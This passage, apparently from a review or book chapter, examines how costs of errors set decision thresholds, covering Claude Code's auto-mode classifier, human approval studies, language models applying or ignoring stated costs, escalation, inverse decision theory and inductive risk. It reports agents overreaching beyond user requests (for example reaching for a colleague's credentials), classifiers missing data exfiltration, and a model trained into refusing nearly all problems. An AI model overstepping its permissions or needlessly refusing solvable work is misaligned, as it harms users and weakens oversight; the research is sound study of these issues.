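For the hard rules, the cost ratio is in effect infinite. By default, they cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which auto mode is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. The user can still do this by switching to another mode or running the command personally, so a false exclusion only adds a manual step. An infinite cost ratio would be crippling if it made the action impossible. Hard rules also prevent the most common kind of miss, because the classifier no longer has to decide whether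 the user consented, though it can still fail to detect that a command sends data out.

Users and organisations can add their own hard and soft rules in ordinary language. A company can use such a rule to protect a particular database without estimating what losing it would cost.

### Comparing auto mode with human review

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who run the agent without checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action. A later experiment tested how carefully people review actions in practice.

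A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

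The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a false inclusion did them almost no harm. People may be more careful with their own work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's real misses involved doubtful consent. The experiment counted only false inclusions, so it can't show which kind of review has the lower total cost.

Even so, the result makes it doubtful that asking a person is a safe fallback. The example in the previous section assumed a mentor who overlooks one dangerous action in ten, but these testers overlooked more than eight in ten. People may pay more attention to a request that follows several blocks than to one in a long run of routine requests, but the experiment didn't test requests that follow a block. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests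 that they read some requests more closely than others.

### Grading the harm

Anthropic has also tried to measure how bad the errors are. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

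| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Harm to a production system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of a company's source code |

Actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

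This comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their mode, possibly based on the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if serious harm is equally common in both.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) also grade an action's harm separately from its overeagerness, meaning how far it exceeds what the user asked for, each from 1 to 10. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a language model play the user from there, steering the agent towards a situation in which it might overreach. In one situation, the system rejects the agent's own password or key while a colleague's is in a nearby file. Across 900 such continuations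 with three models from other companies, the average overeagerness scores were between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score.

An average severity score can misrepresent harm. It treats one action with a score of 9 as no worse than nine actions with a score of 1, although losing a production database may be thousands of times worse than a trivial overstep. Anthropic's count of actions at severity 7 or more has a similar problem, because it gives deleted rows the same weight as a leak of all the company's code.

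To use such grades in the threshold rule, someone would have to specify how much worse each level is than the one below it. An action at 10 is as bad as eight actions at 7 if each step on Anthropic's scale doubles the harm, but as bad as 1,000 of them if each step multiplies it by ten. The scale also doesn't grade needless blocks, so it can't be used to estimate how bad a false exclusion is.

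## Language models told the costs, or not told

The classifier in auto mode is a language model that works from written rules. A developer could instead tell a language model how bad each error is and let it work out the threshold. The model would then have to estimate a probability, keep that estimate the same whatever the stakes, and choose the action the threshold rule implies. Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models (2 to 12 billion parameters) on this.

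### Acting against a stated probability

The team took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and wrote a short description of each case. A model first estimated the probability of an event from the description alone. In a separate conversation, it received the same description with two possible actions and their payoffs, and gave both a probability and a decision.

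One case is the student from the earlier college example, a 27-year-old who entered with a rank of 120 out of 200, has no scholarship, and passed none of four courses in the first semester or five in the second. The model must give the probability that the student drops out and choose between INTERVENE (offering academic support) and HOLD. The prompt states the two costs, 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, but not the threshold of 0.091 that they imply. At that threshold, the decision contradicts the probability in both "0.6, HOLD" and "0.05, INTERVENE".

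The team used five pairs of costs, which set the threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. They also presented each choice in eight ways without changing the threshold, for example as an insurance policy, a bet, or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the event.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer. Decisions made by coin toss would contradict it about half the time. The larger models were barely better than the smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the others.

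The payoffs also changed the models' probability estimates, although the evidence was identical. Estimates given without reasoning shifted by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Suppose a model puts the student's risk at 5% from the description alone and at 20% once it sees the costs. It then intervenes, which is consistent with 20%, so this case isn't counted as a contradiction. If the estimate rose because missing a dropout has a high cost, the model has counted that cost twice, like the pneumonia classifier with costs in both its training and its threshold. The team measured only the size of the shifts, so the estimates could have risen or fallen.

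### Training the rule into a model

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. The targets didn't use real outcomes, so this training teaches consistency rather than accuracy. The three models that already reasoned well learned to write out the calculation, and they misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items presented in familiar ways.

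The decision rule carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. Models trained to answer without reasoning still misapplied the costs on 16% to 43% of items when the training had left out a whole class of presentations. New presentations hardly affected the stability of the probabilities, but new subjects made the shifts in them two to three times as large. A novel case may have both a new subject and a new presentation, so both problems could arise.

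Putting the costs into the reward may teach something much cruder. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned whether to answer at all, but not which problems to answer. It practised school mathematics and earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong one. About 70% of its answers were right, so answering everything scores better on average than always declining if the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a quarter of this break-even penalty, the trained model declined only 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At that higher penalty, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 0.90, as it probably was for many of those problems.

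### When a cost is missing

In the second part of their study, Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs from half of the items. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence of similar length stating that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to choose which cost was missing from four options: the cost of acting needlessly, the cost of failing to act, both, or neither. When a cost is missing, the right response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

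Without training or reasoning, the models picked the right option on 11% to 43% of items. Half of the items were complete, so a model that always answered "neither is missing" would have scored 50%. Each of these models therefore got some complete items wrong, and the one that scored 11% got at least 78% of them wrong. This means the low scores are not only due to models proceeding without the information they need.

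Training the models to answer without reasoning raised the score to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five. But models trained both to spot missing costs and to apply the costs given made worse decisions, misapplying the costs on 12% to 27% of complete items. Results were better when one trained model looked for missing costs and passed the complete items to another. For five of the six models, this pair handled 88% to 99% of all items correctly.

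This is encouraging for novel cases, where usually nobody has stated the cost. A model that detects the missing cost can request it instead of assuming a number, and even small models can learn to do this. But the test is much easier than a real novel case. Each item comes from a row in a table and has one yes-or-no outcome. Every prompt has a place for each of the two costs, and the answer options list what might be missing. The missing cost also exists, because the team removed it. If a robot's options include throwing out the crockery and its owner has never thought about that, the owner may have no figure to give.

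A prompt can also state the costs of both errors but leave out the cost that matters. If an offer of support convinces some students that the college expects them to fail, a prompt that omits this harm would still look complete, and a model trained in this way would presumably make the offer.

In other cases, declining to decide is too cautious. If the student has a 90% chance of dropping out, holding has an expected cost of 900, while intervening has an expected cost of one tenth the cost of unnecessary support. Intervening is better unless unnecessary support costs more than 9,000, and a college can rule that out for a 45-minute conversation without knowing the exact figure. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish options that are best only under certain ways of filling in the missing preferences from options that are best under all of them. A question is worth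 asking only if some plausible answer would change the choice.

### The costs that choices imply

A model that doesn't ask about a missing cost still has to act, and its choices imply some cost ratio. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these ratios on four medical diagnoses for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, either made a diagnosis or deferred.

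If a model diagnoses diabetes in patients to whom it gives a 25% probability but not in those at 15%, its threshold is around 20%. It is then treating a missed case as about four times as bad as a false alarm. Real choices are less tidy, so the team assumed that a model picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(−expected cost of the action).

The expected costs of the two diagnoses are the same as in the threshold rule, and deferring has a fixed cost. The team then looked for the costs that made the observed choices most probable. As before, only the ratios between these costs are meaningful.

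They also asked the models for the relative costs directly. The reported cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm, was often higher than the one inferred from the models' choices. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicts correctly. For the last column, the team added the model's earlier probability to the prompt and inferred the costs again.

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the probability in the prompt |
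|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the team fitted them to the same decisions. The team also asked what the relative costs should be in a system that supports diagnosis, which is not quite the same as asking how the model itself behaves. A model could answer sensibly without following its own answer. Either way, asking a model doesn't tell developers which ratio it acts on.

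The inferred ratio is also not a fixed trait of the model. Some models deferred almost every time until the prompt included a probability, and then became much more decisive, even when the number was their own earlier estimate. This side effect makes the effect of better information hard to predict. When models were given accurate probabilities, the improvement predicted from their original ratios had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). Stating the costs usually moved the inferred ratios in the right direction, but GPT-5's ratio moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

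Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investment choices and found a similar mix of consistent and unstable preferences. All twelve were averse to risk when the instructions didn't specify a risk preference, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who delegate decisions can't specify their preferences for every choice in advance, so the model uses its own defaults for the rest. Yet adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one over the other, which makes these defaults a poor substitute for stated costs.

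### When to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied models that can hand a decision to a person. They use the same rule as Brom did for human review. If an escalation costs c_l and a wrong action costs c_w, the model should act when its probability of being right is at least

1 − c_l/c_w.

If a wrong action is as bad as four escalations, the threshold is 75%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models four tasks based on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got approval. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They fitted a line to these choices to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last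 column below applies the threshold rule to their results.

| Model | Implied threshold | Escalations that one wrong action would have to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio fits |

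A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would unknowingly multiply the implied cost of a mistake by about five. These implied costs are rough summaries, because some models escalated more at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones.

The pair estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure and working backwards from how often the model escalated. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates ranged from 38 points too low for one group of loans to 27 points too high for one group of online comments, although its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%.

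Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Reasoning alone made no difference, but the two together raised the share to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the stated cost and more reasoning together raised the share from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected costs made its choices almost perfect, even on a task left out of the training. When the trained model wasn't told its accuracy, however, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio of four. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its accuracy, which nobody supplies in a novel case.

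### Abstaining often is not applying a threshold

A model that often declines to answer may be responding to the invitation to decline rather than to the costs of errors, so its abstention rate alone doesn't show that it is following a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave factual questions to twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

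Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite behavior in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models kept answering very hard exam questions as the stated penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the shifting probabilities in the student experiment, but that experiment compared prompts with and without payoffs. Mentioning stakes may matter more than their size, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

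Both studies also tried applying the threshold to the model's confidence from outside, instead of letting the model decide. In the exam experiment, this improved the average score of all ten models at high penalties. Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.517 to −0.169, but it was so overconfident that it still scored below the zero it would have earned by refusing every question. Moon first corrected the models' confidence with labelled questions, and the outside threshold then clearly beat the models' own choices at 0.5. When the labelled questions came from a different collection, however, the outside threshold could do worse than never answering.

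### More capable models

Stronger models respond to stated costs better, but not reliably. Moon reports that the four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily judge better when to hold back. In *UtilityBench* (2026), which gives each question its own cost of error, GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the older GPT-5. But it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused, and its overall score was lower. All 20 models in that test ran without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning had made a large difference to escalation.

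The most favourable results come from emergency medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three smaller models on 1,248 descriptions of patients. They told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios from 100:1 to 1:100. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with little reasoning, while GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly responded to them. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios. A model that treats a ratio of 100:1 as 20:1 would send patients to hospital only when the risk of an emergency is above 4.8%, instead of 1%.

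When prompts didn't state the costs, the implied cost ratios varied widely between models and between levels of reasoning. The team thinks this explains much of an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The team couldn't test the service itself, which had since changed.

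An implied cost ratio can make a model look more careful than it is, because the ratio depends on the model's own probabilities. Suppose half of the patients to whom a model gives a 15% risk need emergency care. If the model refers patients only above 20%, it appears to treat a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, yet it sends all of these patients home. Most of the models in the study were poorly calibrated. The team therefore suggests that a hospital state its cost ratio and use a sample of its own reviewed cases to find the threshold that works best for that model. This can correct for poor calibration as long as the model still ranks patients well and new patients resemble the reviewed ones.

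## Inferring the costs from people's decisions

A hospital can state its cost ratio only if someone there knows it. People are often unsure of such numbers, but they constantly make decisions that depend on them. A user who approves some doubtful deletions and refuses others is applying a threshold, and an observer can infer the ratio from it, as with the language models. This approach is called inverse decision theory. Earlier researchers had proposed it for doctors' treatment decisions, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analysed it.

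### Why only doubtful cases help

In their model, an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and knows the probability p that "yes" is right in each case. The two costs are rescaled to add up to 1, so a false inclusion costs c and a false exclusion costs 1 − c. The person should say yes when p is at least c, so c is the threshold as well as the cost of a false inclusion. The cost ratio is c/(1 − c). The observer finds c by looking for the probability at which the decisions switch from no to yes.

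Suppose a user approves deleting a file that has a 93% chance of being disposable but refuses to delete one that has an 88% chance. The user's threshold is between these two, so the cost ratio is between 0.88/0.12 and 0.93/0.07, or about 7 and 13. If the user had instead approved at 99% and refused at 1%, the ratio could be anything from 1/99 to 99. Almost everyone would make those two decisions, so we would learn very little about this user from them.

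Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how much the decision-maker values public health compared with freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right answer is obvious in every case, no method can determine c, however many decisions it uses.

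### How many decisions it takes

For someone who follows the threshold rule perfectly, any threshold that fits all the decisions is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here p_c measures how common cases are near the threshold. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, p_c is 1, and it takes 185 decisions to be 95% sure of finding c to within 0.02. For a true cost ratio of 10, this puts the estimated ratio between about 8 and 13. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 1,845 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better in general.

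Inferring a high cost ratio takes far more data. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold c is 0.999, and an error of 0.0005 in c means the inferred ratio could be anywhere from about 670 to 2,000. Even that precision takes about 7,400 decisions if all probabilities are equally common. The observer would also have to know the probabilities to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

People don't always use all the evidence. A doctor in a busy emergency room might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows this, it can calculate the probabilities from those two measurements and apply the same formula. The main condition is that raising c can change the doctor's decision from yes to no, but never from no to yes. Rules based on a fixed set of measurements satisfy this condition.

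If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it has to infer those too. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the possible kinds of rule differ as c changes, and without it c can be impossible to identify. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, no amount of data is enough to identify c, because mistakes near the threshold cost so little that many values of c remain possible.

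### Asking which classifier is better

An observer may wait a long time for informative decisions. Asking questions, as in *metric elicitation*, is faster. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing someone the results of two classifiers and asking which they prefer. Suppose that, on the same files, classifier A deletes 5 needed files and leaves 100 disposable ones, while classifier B deletes 10 and leaves 50. Someone who prefers A thinks 5 extra wrong deletions are worse than 50 extra leftover files, so their cost ratio is above 10.

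The method searches for the threshold the person likes best. The person likes the results steadily more as the threshold rises to that point, then steadily less. In each round, the person compares classifiers at evenly spaced thresholds and the method discards half of the remaining range, so one more round halves the error. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer questions.

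A round takes at most three questions (Hiranandani, 2021, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*), so fifteen questions are enough to narrow the threshold to a range 1/32 wide. Reaching the same precision by observation would take about 240 decisions under the formula above, if all probabilities were equally common.

In the first tests, a program with preset weights for the two errors answered the questions. On artificial data, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. On real data, it had trouble with small samples, where neighbouring thresholds can give identical results. At the strictest tolerance, it failed in 79% of attempts on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and in 57% on a dataset with 19,020. At the loosest tolerance, the failure rates were 7% and 0%. The preset weights never differed by more than a factor of about six, so the results are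 weak evidence of how the method would perform at ratios of 100 or 1,000.

### Ten people and a cancer classifier

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first user study. Ten people, only two of whom reported any knowledge of healthcare, compared breast cancer classifiers using diagrams of each classifier's results per 100 patients. After the search, each participant answered 15 more questions about random pairs of results, and the team compared these answers with the ones predicted from the inferred ratio.

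| Cost of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm | People | Agreement on the extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100% and 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 87%, 93% and 93% |
| 31 | 2 | 87% and 100% |

All ten knew that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers, which is the main argument for the method.

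The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no other method for comparison. If the random pairs differed equally in all directions, people with ratios of 7 and 31 would give the same answer to about 96% of the extra questions. Even someone who thought both errors equally bad would agree with someone whose ratio was 7 on about 80% of them. Fifteen questions are too few to distinguish such ratios reliably.

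The search is also coarse at the extremes. Its final range for the two people with a ratio of 31 runs from about 20 to 63. Most participants told the interviewer they preferred the classifier that missed fewer cancers, although some also considered the false alarms. Someone who considered only missed cancers would get a ratio of 63, but no finite ratio describes that rule.

More recent work extends the method, but it's still unclear how well it works with people. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added money and delay to the comparison and tested it on synthetic data. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, use a similar search for classifiers that may give several possible answers. In one of their examples, an ordinary classifier is right in 80% of cases, while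 a cautious one gives a single right answer in 65% and a pair containing the right answer in another 20%. If a user likes the two classifiers equally, a correct pair is worth three quarters as much to them as a correct single answer. In tests on standard datasets, the search recovered preset values.

They also warn that the choice of examples can decide the outcome. If the user sees only cases that the ordinary classifier gets right, the user will always choose that classifier. Laidlaw and Russell object more broadly to such questions because people may judge a described trade-off differently from one they experience.

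People also reveal the costs of errors by how long they check before deciding. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) infers these costs from when a decision maker stops gathering evidence. Each observation has a cost of 1, so the costs of both errors are measured relative to the cost of one observation. The method requires knowing how many observations the decision maker makes on average in several settings with different error costs.

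### Separating costs from beliefs

Inverse decision theory requires knowing the probabilities on which the person acts, which may differ from the true ones. Suppose a user has a cost ratio of 50 but overestimates the odds that a file is disposable by a factor of five. This user approves a deletion whenever the true odds are at least 10 to 1, as does a well-informed user with a cost ratio of 10, so we can't tell the two apart from any record of their decisions.

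In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) studied this problem in the decisions of New York City judges, who must predict whether a defendant will come back to court if released before trial. Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions fits some combination of preferences and private information. The judge may have learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. The data also don't show whether detained defendants would have come back.

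Rambachan therefore assumes that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how bad the judge considers each error. Because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, comparing judges also gives bounds on how risky the detained defendants could have been. If a judge releases a group that is riskier than a detained group even within these bounds, no cost ratio can explain the decisions, provided the assumptions hold. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Their estimates differed too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

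Differences in skill cause a similar problem. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) shows that studies of radiologists and other decision makers can partly separate skill from preferences if cases are assigned almost at random. A radiologist who misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms than a colleague may weigh the errors differently, while one who does worse on both is probably less skilled.

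A more direct solution is to ask people for their probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues did with language models. But someone who can't put a number on the costs may not be able to put one on the risk either.

### When the ratio changes

Both methods give a single ratio, but people may apply different ratios to different kinds of cases. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* asked about screening for bowel cancer. On average, participants would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, but only 6 to find one more polyp, a growth that may become cancerous. If these trade-offs are read as cost ratios, the probability threshold for investigating is about 0.04% for cancer and 14% for a polyp. An observer who pooled the cancer and polyp decisions could infer a threshold that is wrong for both.

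Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for each group of cases, mainly to test fairness, for example by checking whether a doctor applies different ratios to insured and uninsured patients. The observer must know which groups matter and have enough decisions for each.

A ratio can also change over time. For example, a user who has just lost an important file may become more cautious for a while. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) lets the inferred preferences change from one period to the next, but notes that small changes in the observed decisions can cause large changes in the estimates.

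People may not apply any ratio consistently. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) tested whether people's choices fit expected utility theory, the basis of the threshold rule. When prices changed, people adjusted in the direction the theory predicts, but not by the amount it predicts. A ratio inferred at one level of stakes may therefore be wrong at another, even in foreseen cases.

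### When the mix of cases changes

Laidlaw and Russell assume that cases come from one fixed, known distribution. But the same evidence can imply different probabilities in different settings. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without. Where half the scans show cancer, the shadow means a 95% chance of cancer, but where 1% do, it means only a 17% chance. An observer who applied the 95% figure in the second setting would think radiologists were ignoring very likely cancers and conclude that they hardly minded missing one.

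*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared ordinary breast screening with a laboratory test that had many more cancers, and found that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. The study suggests that a substantial part of the difference may come from how people search for rare things. If so, the extra misses are failures of attention, and a cost ratio inferred from them would be too low.

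The mix of cases also affects metric elicitation. About 35% of the cases in the dataset Ali and colleagues used were malignant. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% are, so a diagram of results per 100 patients would usually show no missed cancers. Hiranandani recommends showing results for a larger number of patients, which also makes similar classifiers easier to tell apart.

### Approval from habit

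A person who approves everything without reading it gives the observer no information about c, because someone with a cost ratio of 1,000 would leave the same record as someone with a ratio of 1. The observer might mistake these approvals for considered decisions and conclude that the person doesn't mind harm.

Suppose a user approves nine requests in ten without reading them and judges the tenth carefully, with a threshold of 0.9. Of the requests that have only a 50% chance of being harmless, the user still approves 90%. No single threshold fits all of the user's decisions, and the one that fits the most accepts everything. A system that adopted it would assign almost no cost to harmful actions. Similarly, most testers in the Claude Code experiment approved a dangerous command, but we can't tell from their approvals whether they missed the danger or didn't care about it.

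If people refuse only after reading a request, their refusals are more informative than their approvals. If a user refuses a request with an 88% chance of being harmless, the threshold is above 0.88 and the cost ratio is above about 7, however many other requests the user approved without reading. But if the user reads only one request in ten, finding such a refusal takes about ten times as many requests, and the approvals no longer provide an upper limit on the threshold or the cost ratio.

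To get an upper limit, the observer must know which approvals were deliberate. Hiranandani recommends recording how long people take to answer, because participants in the user study seemed to spend longer on close comparisons. A user who approves every request within a second is probably not weighing the risks. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the user may have read the request carefully or been away from the screen.

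## Whether costs can be estimated for cases nobody foresaw

A cost ratio inferred from people's decisions reflects the kinds of cases they have already faced. When a case is unlike any of those, someone has to estimate the costs without past decisions to infer them from. Philosophers of science have debated a related question since the 1950s, whether scientists must consider how serious an error would be before they accept a hypothesis.

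### Belt buckles and polio vaccine

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

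Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the problem in this form. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before, so they had no earlier errors to learn from.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a hypothesis has no cost of error until someone says what they will use it for. Suppose tests give a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all can't serve both. The strictest threshold would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse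 for scientific laws, which bear on a great variety of choices. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should either report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated the first of these suggestions, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and needs some standard for doing so. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but admitted that this was one of several serious difficulties for the view.

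In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) objects that the costs of error matter long before anyone reports a probability. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, researchers compare exposed animals with unexposed ones, and some animals in both groups usually have cancer. In a given experiment, a stricter test of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers make similar choices when they classify doubtful observations and interpret the results. The public officials who use the findings may never hear about these choices, so they can't adjust for them. Douglas calls this problem *inductive risk*, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

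Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to a contest in which computer models had little success predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, social policy may be less effective than it could be. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on prediction systems that don't work.

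### Leaving the costs to someone else

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies the dispute to binary classifiers. Developers who train a bank's loan classifier with different costs for its two errors have to decide how much the bank values security compared with taking risks, and that judgment becomes part of the finished model. But Karaca agrees with Jeffrey that one part of the work, measuring how well a model's predictions match the test data, requires no social values, though judging whether the match is good enough for a particular use does.

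In the chest X-ray experiments, the method that did better was to train the model without costs and apply them afterwards. This resembles Jeffrey's first suggestion, since the model supplies a probability and each hospital applies its own costs. Two hospitals that disagree about how bad it is to miss a case of pneumonia can use the same model, just as the doctor and the vet can use the same report on the vaccine.

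*Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (Birch, 2023) proposes something similar for patients who don't outwardly respond after a brain injury. In a 2019 study, Claassen and colleagues gave 104 such patients spoken commands and used a classifier to detect responses in recordings of their brain activity. It detected responses in 16 patients, but the team thought about five of these were probably statistical flukes. Birch argues that the team accepted so many false findings because they were more worried about missing a responsive patient.

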